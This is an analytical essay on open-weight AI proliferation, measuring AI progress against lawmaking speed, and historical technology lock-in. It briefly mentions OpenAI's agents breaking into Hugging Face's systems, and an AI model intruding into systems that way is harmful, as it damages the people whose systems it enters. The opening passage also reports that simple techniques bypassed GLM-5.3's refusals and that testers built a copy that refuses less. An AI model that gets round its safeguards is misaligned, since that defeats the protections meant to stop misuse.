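Recent tests suggest that these built-in refusals are weak even before anyone removes them. Kimi K3's refusals did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers easily got past this. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Kumari writes that they also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and kept most of its ordinary abilities. These tests cover only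 a few models, and a developer that tried harder might do better. But stronger refusals would have to survive attackers who can modify the model in private for as long as they like.

Developers can still delay publishing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. Two weeks is enough to find and fix a few serious flaws, but it adds little to a lag of several months.

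### Distillation and theft

A developer that is behind can shorten the lag through distillation, which means putting many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. Distillation requires only a customer's access, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it. The stronger model's owner can look for customers who send suspiciously many questions, but a developer can spread its questions across many accounts.

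Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 trailed American models by so much on exploits. If so, distillation shortens the lag more on common tasks than on the hardest ones, which would fit Clark's suspicion that open models generalise less well.

GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the Chrome test four months after Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, a restriction that should have made it harder to distil. Z.ai credits its own training. According to KrASIA, GLM's score on that test rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without any change to the base model. (The score gives credit for partial progress, so it is higher than the share of complete exploits.) Z.ai says the gains appeared as it expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and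 reward. These are a company's claims about its own product, but CAISI measured almost the same starting score, 24 per cent, for GLM-5.2. If Z.ai is right, a rule that applied only to new base models would not have covered the improvement.

Theft would shorten the lag more than anything else. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the frontier model itself, and publishing them could reduce the lag to zero after a single theft. The measured lag therefore describes how quickly followers catch up while the leaders' weights remain secure.

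### Preventing spread or preparing for it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as they restrict nuclear and chemical materials. It proposes that states track advanced chips, stop chip smuggling and help protect model weights from theft, and that companies build in safeguards against misuse. Its main concern is that small groups could cause a catastrophe if AI that can do the work of hackers and virologists became widely available.

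These proposals work best against someone who has to steal a model or train one, and much less well when a well-funded company legally trains a dangerous model and releases it openly. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict the publication of models, and China would have to agree, since Chinese companies made all the open models in the recent cyber assessments. The White House's voluntary reviews of closed models don't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

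Other researchers expect capabilities to spread anyway and want to use the delay. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can strengthen its defences before a capability becomes common. Bernardi and colleagues describe how society could adapt by avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and repairing the damage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, partly because they think non-proliferation is hard to enforce and concentrates power in a few companies.

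Mythos Preview offers some evidence for this approach. Anthropic's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before a comparable open model existed. But finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at about $1,000 per release. Defenders may therefore need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

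How much the lag helps depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose organisations repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every three months. About 40 per cent would still be vulnerable after four months and about 20 per cent after seven, so the three extra months would halve the number of targets. Measures that only slow the spread of a capability can therefore be worthwhile if defenders use the time to make repairs.

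Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Delangue, its chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

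Open models have benefits beyond security. AISI says that organisations can run them without sending data to the developer and can adapt them to particular tasks. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety work requires. An organisation with its own copy also can't suddenly lose access, as customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June. A ban on open release would take these benefits away from all users, most of whom have no interest in hacking.

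The argument for preventing spread is stronger where defence is harder. Programmers can repair a software flaw once they know about it, but Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design. Developing and distributing a treatment might take years. AISI warns that its cyber figures can't be applied to other fields, so biological defenders may not have the same four to seven months, and even that might not be enough. Some defences would work whatever model an attacker used. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that companies that make DNA to order can screen requests and refuse to produce known pathogens.

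## The pace of AI progress against the pace of lawmaking

People who argue that law can't keep up with AI usually compare the two speeds without measuring either. The dates of bills and statutes show how fast lawmaking moves. The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

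### Time horizons and what they miss

Test scores are hard to compare over the years, because models soon reach the top of each test and researchers replace it with a harder one. METR got around this by timing human experts on tasks from several tests and placing them all on one scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest tasks take a person about a second and the hardest take hours. METR then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

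GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February 2026. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After it revised its tests in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Most later estimates are close to four months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to models that reason at length before answering.

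The estimates are least reliable for the best models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test the model on. Even the estimate for an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The central estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but it fell to 27 minutes when METR required an 80 per cent success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

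On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

Companies' own records also show lower success on real work. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He is probably right about the level of ability, but OpenAI's figures less clearly support his claim that real-world progress is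 also much slower than the chart implies. In March, its agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they did better than that on the four-to-eight-hour tasks. At those modest success rates, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

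The main evidence in METR's public report comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Scores on that index rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

That interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

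A single large jump could explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Progress would still have accelerated in that case, but anyone projecting the 1.9 figure forward would overestimate future progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

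So far, AI has mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

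Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR needs companies' cooperation for this kind of work, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

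### Anthropic's response

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

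Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

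In August, Anthropic said that AI did not yet make its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

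Anthropic's official position changed in about three months. A regulator relying on an annual report could have used the August assessment until the following summer.

### Models that the company hasn't released

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anyone who judged AI progress by the models on sale would have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

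Many legal duties begin when a company releases a model. The EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the market. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer makes a new frontier model available to others. A developer can use a model for months before these duties apply, and in that time the model may help build a more capable one.

Both laws partly cover the period before release. The EU requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a compute threshold, though it is less clear whether this applies to a model the company never intends to sell. SB 53 requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The agency learns of the risks this way, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop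 a developer from using a model.

A legal duty could instead begin when training ends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule on 30 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay. Under his proposal, Congress would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety research.

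METR's study took 78 days, so a 90-day wait would give outside evaluators time for a similar one. But inspectors would need to see how a company used its models internally, which is harder to observe than a release. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce the rule.

### How long the laws took

The table counts calendar months from the first proposal to the start of enforcement.

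| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Duties apply | Enforcement begins | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 64 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | December 2027 | 80 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | August 2028 | 88 |
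| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 |
| US order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No public proposal | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Under 1 |

The 64 months overstate how long the EU took to regulate general-purpose models. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for them. Legislators added these during the negotiations, largely in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. The last 26 of the 64 months came after adoption, because legislators gave companies and regulators time to prepare.

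The EU then postponed its rules on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The postponement did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so it has little direct effect on frontier developers. The amendment took only about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to entry into force in July 2026. The EU can therefore legislate in less than a year when its institutions agree, at least on a narrow amendment that gives companies more time.

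California's twelve months for SB 53 exclude the work on an earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Counting from then, California took 23 months to get an enforceable law, about as long as New York. The June order was much faster because the Commerce Department used powers that Congress had granted years earlier.

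### Counting the doublings

If AI time horizons doubled every seven months, they would double about nine times in 64 months. If models could handle one-minute tasks when the Commission made its proposal, later models would be able to handle tasks of more than eight hours by the time enforcement began. The real increase was probably larger, because progress sped up. If the doubling time was seven months until the start of 2024 and four months afterwards, time horizons doubled about twelve times, growing more than 5,000-fold.

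State laws take effect sooner, but even a fast legislature will be dealing with considerably more capable models by then. Over SB 53's twelve months, time horizons would grow about threefold if they doubled every seven months and eightfold if they doubled every four. Over the RAISE Act's 22 months, they would grow about ninefold or 45-fold, respectively.

### What a doubling means for a law

A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks adds little risk, but a later doubling may let a model carry out a whole cyberattack without help. Danger also depends on who can use the model and how good the defences are. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless to a company that needs reliable results but useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The number of doublings therefore doesn't measure how much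 more dangerous AI became while the EU was legislating, and the increase could be small or very large.

Laws also become outdated at different rates. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model that can work for 16 hours as for one that can work for four minutes. But a compute threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities can become a poor guide to danger within a few years, and so can a required test once every new model passes it.

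General duties last longer partly because they leave the details to the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but largely lets them choose their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report. Such changes can be sensible when the old threshold no longer measures the danger well. But a company could also weaken a threshold it was about to cross, and a law that required only disclosure would not stop it. General duties therefore still need outsiders who can judge whether a company's policy is adequate.

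Legislators can also let an agency update the technical details. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the compute threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.8 in those three to six months, much less than in the time it takes to pass a new act. SB 53 is slower to update because only the legislature can change its definitions, although a state department reviews them each year.

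Agencies can use delegated powers to weaken rules as quickly as to strengthen them. The US Commerce Department relaxed its policy on exporting chips to China in January 2026 and tightened its rules on renting them in November, without a new act of Congress either time. An agency also needs up-to-date information to use its powers well. METR needed eleven weeks to study one cooperative company and was still very uncertain afterwards. A regulator with a legal right to the same data could keep monitoring the company between studies, and the company couldn't decide what the regulator left out of its official findings.

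### Whether speed alone closes the window

The pace of AI progress alone hasn't closed the window for requiring disclosure, incident reporting or audits. These measures apply to companies that a government can identify, and they remain useful as models improve. A legislature that adopts them a year late loses a year of information but can still learn about the next model.

Slow lawmaking is a much bigger problem for measures that have to take effect before an irreversible event, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights. A law proposed in December 2026 would become enforceable in December 2027 at SB 53's pace, in October 2028 at the RAISE Act's, and in April 2032 at the pace of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The choice of legal procedure could therefore change the date by more than four years.

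Even the fastest of these could be too slow if research accelerates further. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. METR's evidence is too uncertain to show that this will happen, especially since the models still do poorly on tasks that require judgement. But if it did, a government that had not already given an agency the power to act would have little chance of passing a new law in time.

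## Lock-in and escape in past technologies

Arthur's model shows how small early events can decide which technology wins, but not how often that has happened. Economists have argued about this for forty years, mostly over the typewriter keyboard.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard keyboard takes its name, QWERTY, from its first six letters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the letters on his typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 but sold few machines at first. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 of them in the United States. Rival designs soon avoided jams by eliminating type bars, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with a row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words.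 Even so, by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David attributed QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the layout most typists knew. Typists could not easily relearn a layout, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so the makers of rival machines switched to QWERTY. Economists call this lock-in, which occurs when switching is so difficult or expensive that it doesn't happen, even if the alternative is better.

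David believed that the layout patented in the 1930s by August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, was better than QWERTY. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They described their search for that evidence in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason magazine. After several major libraries failed to find the Navy report, they located a copy at an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts.

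| Trial | Who trained | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 typists on Dvorak, 18 on QWERTY | Dvorak group 75 per cent faster, QWERTY group 28 per cent faster | Unmatched groups, whose speeds the Navy measured differently |
| General Services Administration (GSA), 1956 | 10 typists on Dvorak, then 10 matched typists on QWERTY | Dvorak group needed over 100 hours to regain its old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group | Few typists; doubts about the impartiality of the man who ran it |
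| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 typists on Dvorak | 2.6 per cent faster after 104 hours | No QWERTY group |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists on Dvorak | Up to 97.6 per cent of their old speed after 100 hours | No QWERTY group |

The Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it averaged the first four tests and the last four, which hid some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Correcting for it would raise that gain from 28 per cent to roughly 50, still well short of the Dvorak group's 75. The rest of the difference could be due to the layout or to the typists. The Dvorak group started slowly despite above-average dexterity, so it had plenty of room to improve on any keyboard. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert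 on such studies and reportedly ran the trial.

The GSA, which buys equipment for the US government, ran a better experiment because it gave both groups extra training. But according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out facts about Earle Strong, who directed the trial. Strong had reportedly opposed the new layout before he tested it.

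Even if the Western Electric result is right, few typists had much reason to switch. Someone who typed for 1,000 hours a year would save about 25 of them, so recovering the 104 hours of training would take about four years. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states the general rule that people stay with the old technology unless the future gains are worth more than the cost of switching.

David's claim that history shaped the outcome has held up better than his claim that the wrong keyboard won. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) checked the story using probability theory and electronic searches, and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's development. Liebowitz and Margolis also overreach in one argument. They point out that computer users can change layouts at almost no cost but seldom do. Users would still have to relearn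 how to type, which is the obstacle David emphasised.

Other economists have used laboratory experiments to test whether markets get locked in to inferior products. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of this in their experimental markets and concluded that the danger existed mainly "in the minds of theorists" (quoted in Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). Their result is some evidence that people can coordinate on a better product when they see one. But participants in an experiment don't have to abandon the years of training or expensive machinery that make switching hard outside the laboratory.

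### How submarines shaped nuclear power

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which run on enriched uranium and use ordinary water as the coolant. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this design dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily. The Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines, and its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. When the United States wanted a civilian power station quickly, engineers adapted a naval design for the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. By the time other designs were ready for sale, utilities and manufacturers had years of experience with light-water reactors.

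Public money reinforced the head start. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. On average, around 40 per cent of this money went to power reactors, or between 4 and 8 per cent of all federal research spending. Congress also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The department estimates that this subsidy was worth at least as much up to 2005 as all the commission's research on civilian reactors between 1954 and 1972, though it calls the figure highly uncertain.

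In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. It agrees with Cowan that light-water reactors became dominant instead for mostly non-technical reasons.

It is less clear that the world lost a better reactor. Cowan wrote that light water "is considered inferior", and its rivals had advantages. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter, which lets them turn more of their heat into electricity, and Canada's heavy-water reactors don't need enriched uranium. But Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors ran years late and far over budget, and France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, partly to save money. Some of light water's cost advantage came from experience that American taxpayers had already paid for, so these comparisons are slightly unfair to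 the alternatives. Nobody has spent as much on the other designs, and we don't know how good they would have become if someone had.

Unlike QWERTY's dominance, this outcome began with a government decision. The Navy sensibly chose a design that suited submarines, and power companies inherited it even though their needs were different. An early government commitment can therefore cause lock-in as well as prevent it.

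### Carbon lock-in

The keyboard and reactor cases each involve a single product. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) applied the idea of lock-in to the whole fossil fuel system. He argued that industrial economies stay dependent on fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together and support each other. He called this combination a techno-institutional complex.

His example is the road system. As more people drove, it became profitable to build service stations and motels, which made cars more useful and attracted more drivers. Colleges began to train highway engineers, who passed on the methods they knew. Cement makers, road builders, the rubber industry and motorists' clubs lobbied for public roads, and the new roads brought them more customers and members. Finance also favoured established technologies. Between 1952 and 1995 American companies funded nearly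 90 per cent of their investment from their own earnings, so most of the money went to firms that were already successful, which spent it on improving what they already sold.

A carbon tax or a better engine changes only one part of such a system, and the other parts, often including governments, hinder the change. Unruh cites research showing that laws and agencies take decades to change, so a subsidy can remain after its original purpose is gone. This is a stronger kind of lock-in than Arthur modelled, because the adopters of the leading technology also gain influence over the rules.

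Economists disagree about how much of the delay is lock-in. Engineers keep finding ways to save both energy and money. In 1980 the British government identified savings of 20 per cent, and after the country had made them, a study in 1990 found another 20 per cent. Many economic models assume that people would already have adopted any measure that saved money, so the apparent savings must have hidden costs. The QWERTY debate involves the same disagreement. But fossil fuels do much of their damage to people who neither buy nor sell them, so a technology can be the cheapest choice for its users and still be bad for society.

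Unruh described carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and later argued that escaping it might require forces from outside the system (Unruh 2002). More than twenty years after governments signed the UN climate convention, fossil fuels still supplied roughly 80 per cent of the energy delivered worldwide (Seto 2016).

### How the world stopped making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans. They don't burn and are barely toxic, so they seemed ideal. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

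Governments began with spray cans, the easiest use of CFCs to replace because the cans can work with other gases or a simple pump. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada did the same at around that time. The bans cut total production for a few years. But companies kept finding more uses for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning, and by the time of the Montreal Protocol world production had returned to about its 1974 level.

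In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Falkner (2005) calls the original deal a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. Governments strengthened it in 1990 and in 1992, when they agreed to end almost all production in industrial countries by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them with the cost.

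*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, a research summary from the London School of Economics, says that the production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the treaty. Later conversions also cost less than the earliest ones had suggested. *Technology and learning in a global MAC curve* (2015) examined projects in 145 low-income countries and found that the average cost of eliminating each unit of these chemicals fell in the first part of the phase-out.

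Researchers disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs made the 1987 ozone treaty possible or resulted from it. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made it easier to reach. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the opposite claim by comparing CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. Research and patenting on the substitutes rose substantially after the signing. Using a second, more cautious method, Dugoua estimated that patents increased by about 135 per cent.

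Both accounts can be right. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, studied substitutes in the 1970s but cut back when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation gave it a reason to. Companies therefore knew roughly what could replace CFCs, but nobody would build the factories while CFCs remained cheap and legal. This suggests that governments can regulate before a substitute is finished, as long as they have good grounds to expect one.

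Falkner gives much of the credit for the treaty's later success to business, including both the chemical companies and the firms that used CFCs. The firms that used CFCs had to redesign their own products and factories.

*Technological Change in the Production Sector under the Montreal Protocol* (2015) describes how industry replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs as well. They could do so through the Montreal Protocol because they had designed it for repeated revision.

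Some producers have cheated. After 2012, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter. They used measurements from air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. Because the gas was detectable in the air, they could discover the breach without inspecting factories.

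### Ninety-eight years of leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors who later led the development of CFCs, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. American petrol stations began selling the mixture in 1923. In October 1924 the additive poisoned workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, killing five. Sales stopped while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study.

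People had known from the beginning that lead was poisonous, and engineers knew that alcohol also prevented knocking. But the committee had looked for illness in men who had worked with leaded petrol for only a few years, so it could not have seen what small doses did to children over decades. For the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

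The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which new cars needed to meet limits on smog. Carmakers therefore needed unleaded fuel, whatever they thought about lead and health. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent. The country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

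Other countries took longer. More than a hundred still used leaded petrol when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it in 2002. In 2010 Innospec, the main remaining producer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021.

In 2022, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had too much lead in their blood as young children, and that lead had lowered the population's combined IQ by 824 million points, or 2.6 per person on average. The IQ estimate depends on assumptions about how much each dose lowers IQ, but few researchers doubt that lead damages children's brains. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year.

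### What made escape possible

| Technology | Substitute | Main producers | Evidence of harm | Can past use be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Dvorak layout, with no proven large advantage | Many | Slightly slower typing, at most | Yes, by retraining |
| Light-water reactors | Other designs, less developed | Few | No clear disadvantage against the alternatives | Yes, at great expense |
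| Fossil fuels | Good for some uses, poor for others | Many | Strong, but slow to build up and spread over the world | Barely, since much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |
| CFCs | On sale within a few years of the treaty | Few | Ozone loss that instruments could measure | Slowly, as the ozone layer recovers |
| Leaded petrol | Known from the 1920s | Few | Blood tests, from the 1970s on a national scale | No, for the people it harmed |

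QWERTY may have survived because nobody had much reason to replace it. Nearly every condition favoured phasing out CFCs. Fossil fuels are the hardest to abandon because they have many producers and no single substitute for all their uses.

A substitute and a small number of producers are not enough to escape lock-in. Leaded petrol had both from the start, yet the first large country to phase it out did not begin for half a century. In the 1970s, better measurements made the harm much harder to dispute, and an industry as powerful as the oil companies needed lead-free fuel. Similarly, the companies that gave up CFCs could sell the replacements. A powerful group that gained from the change may have mattered as much as any factor in the table.

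Writers on AI have considered only some of these conditions. Sastry and colleagues' argument for regulating AI through chips relies on the small number of producers. Barnett points out that researchers cannot translate benchmark scores into levels of risk. AI regulators therefore have nothing as convincing as a blood test. Neither source compares frontier AI with these cases systematically. It also isn't obvious what would count as a substitute for a more capable model.

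Whether past use can be undone matters most for the idea of a closing window. Replacing every refrigerator that contained CFCs was expensive but possible. The ozone layer also heals once emissions stop, and the UN's scientific panel expects it to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. With lead, countries could have stopped selling leaded petrol at any time during the century it was in use, but they couldn't reverse the harm to children who had already breathed it. The chance to protect each generation of children ended as they grew up.

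Barnett's ratings reflect a similar distinction. He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, which is comparable to carbon lock-in. He rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Leaded petrol is too hopeful a comparison for such a release, because drivers soon ran out of the fuel once a country stopped selling it, whereas copies of a model don't run out.

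### Why famous cases can mislead

Economists and historians picked these technologies because their stories are striking, so the cases cannot show how often early choices become permanent. David acknowledged this in his original article, where he called his story "simply illustrative" and left open how often such outcomes occur. Many readers ignored the warning. Liebowitz and Margolis counted 28 citations of the article in 1994 alone, and most of those authors repeated the story without questioning it.

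The examples may also be biased towards escape. Liebowitz and Margolis cite technologies that lost their lead, such as mainframe computers and the operating system DOS, as evidence that markets escape from inferior products. But people notice when a technology is replaced, and may never hear of a better design that nobody developed. Liebowitz and Margolis also wrote partly to oppose government intervention in technology markets, while some of the people they criticised wanted more of it.

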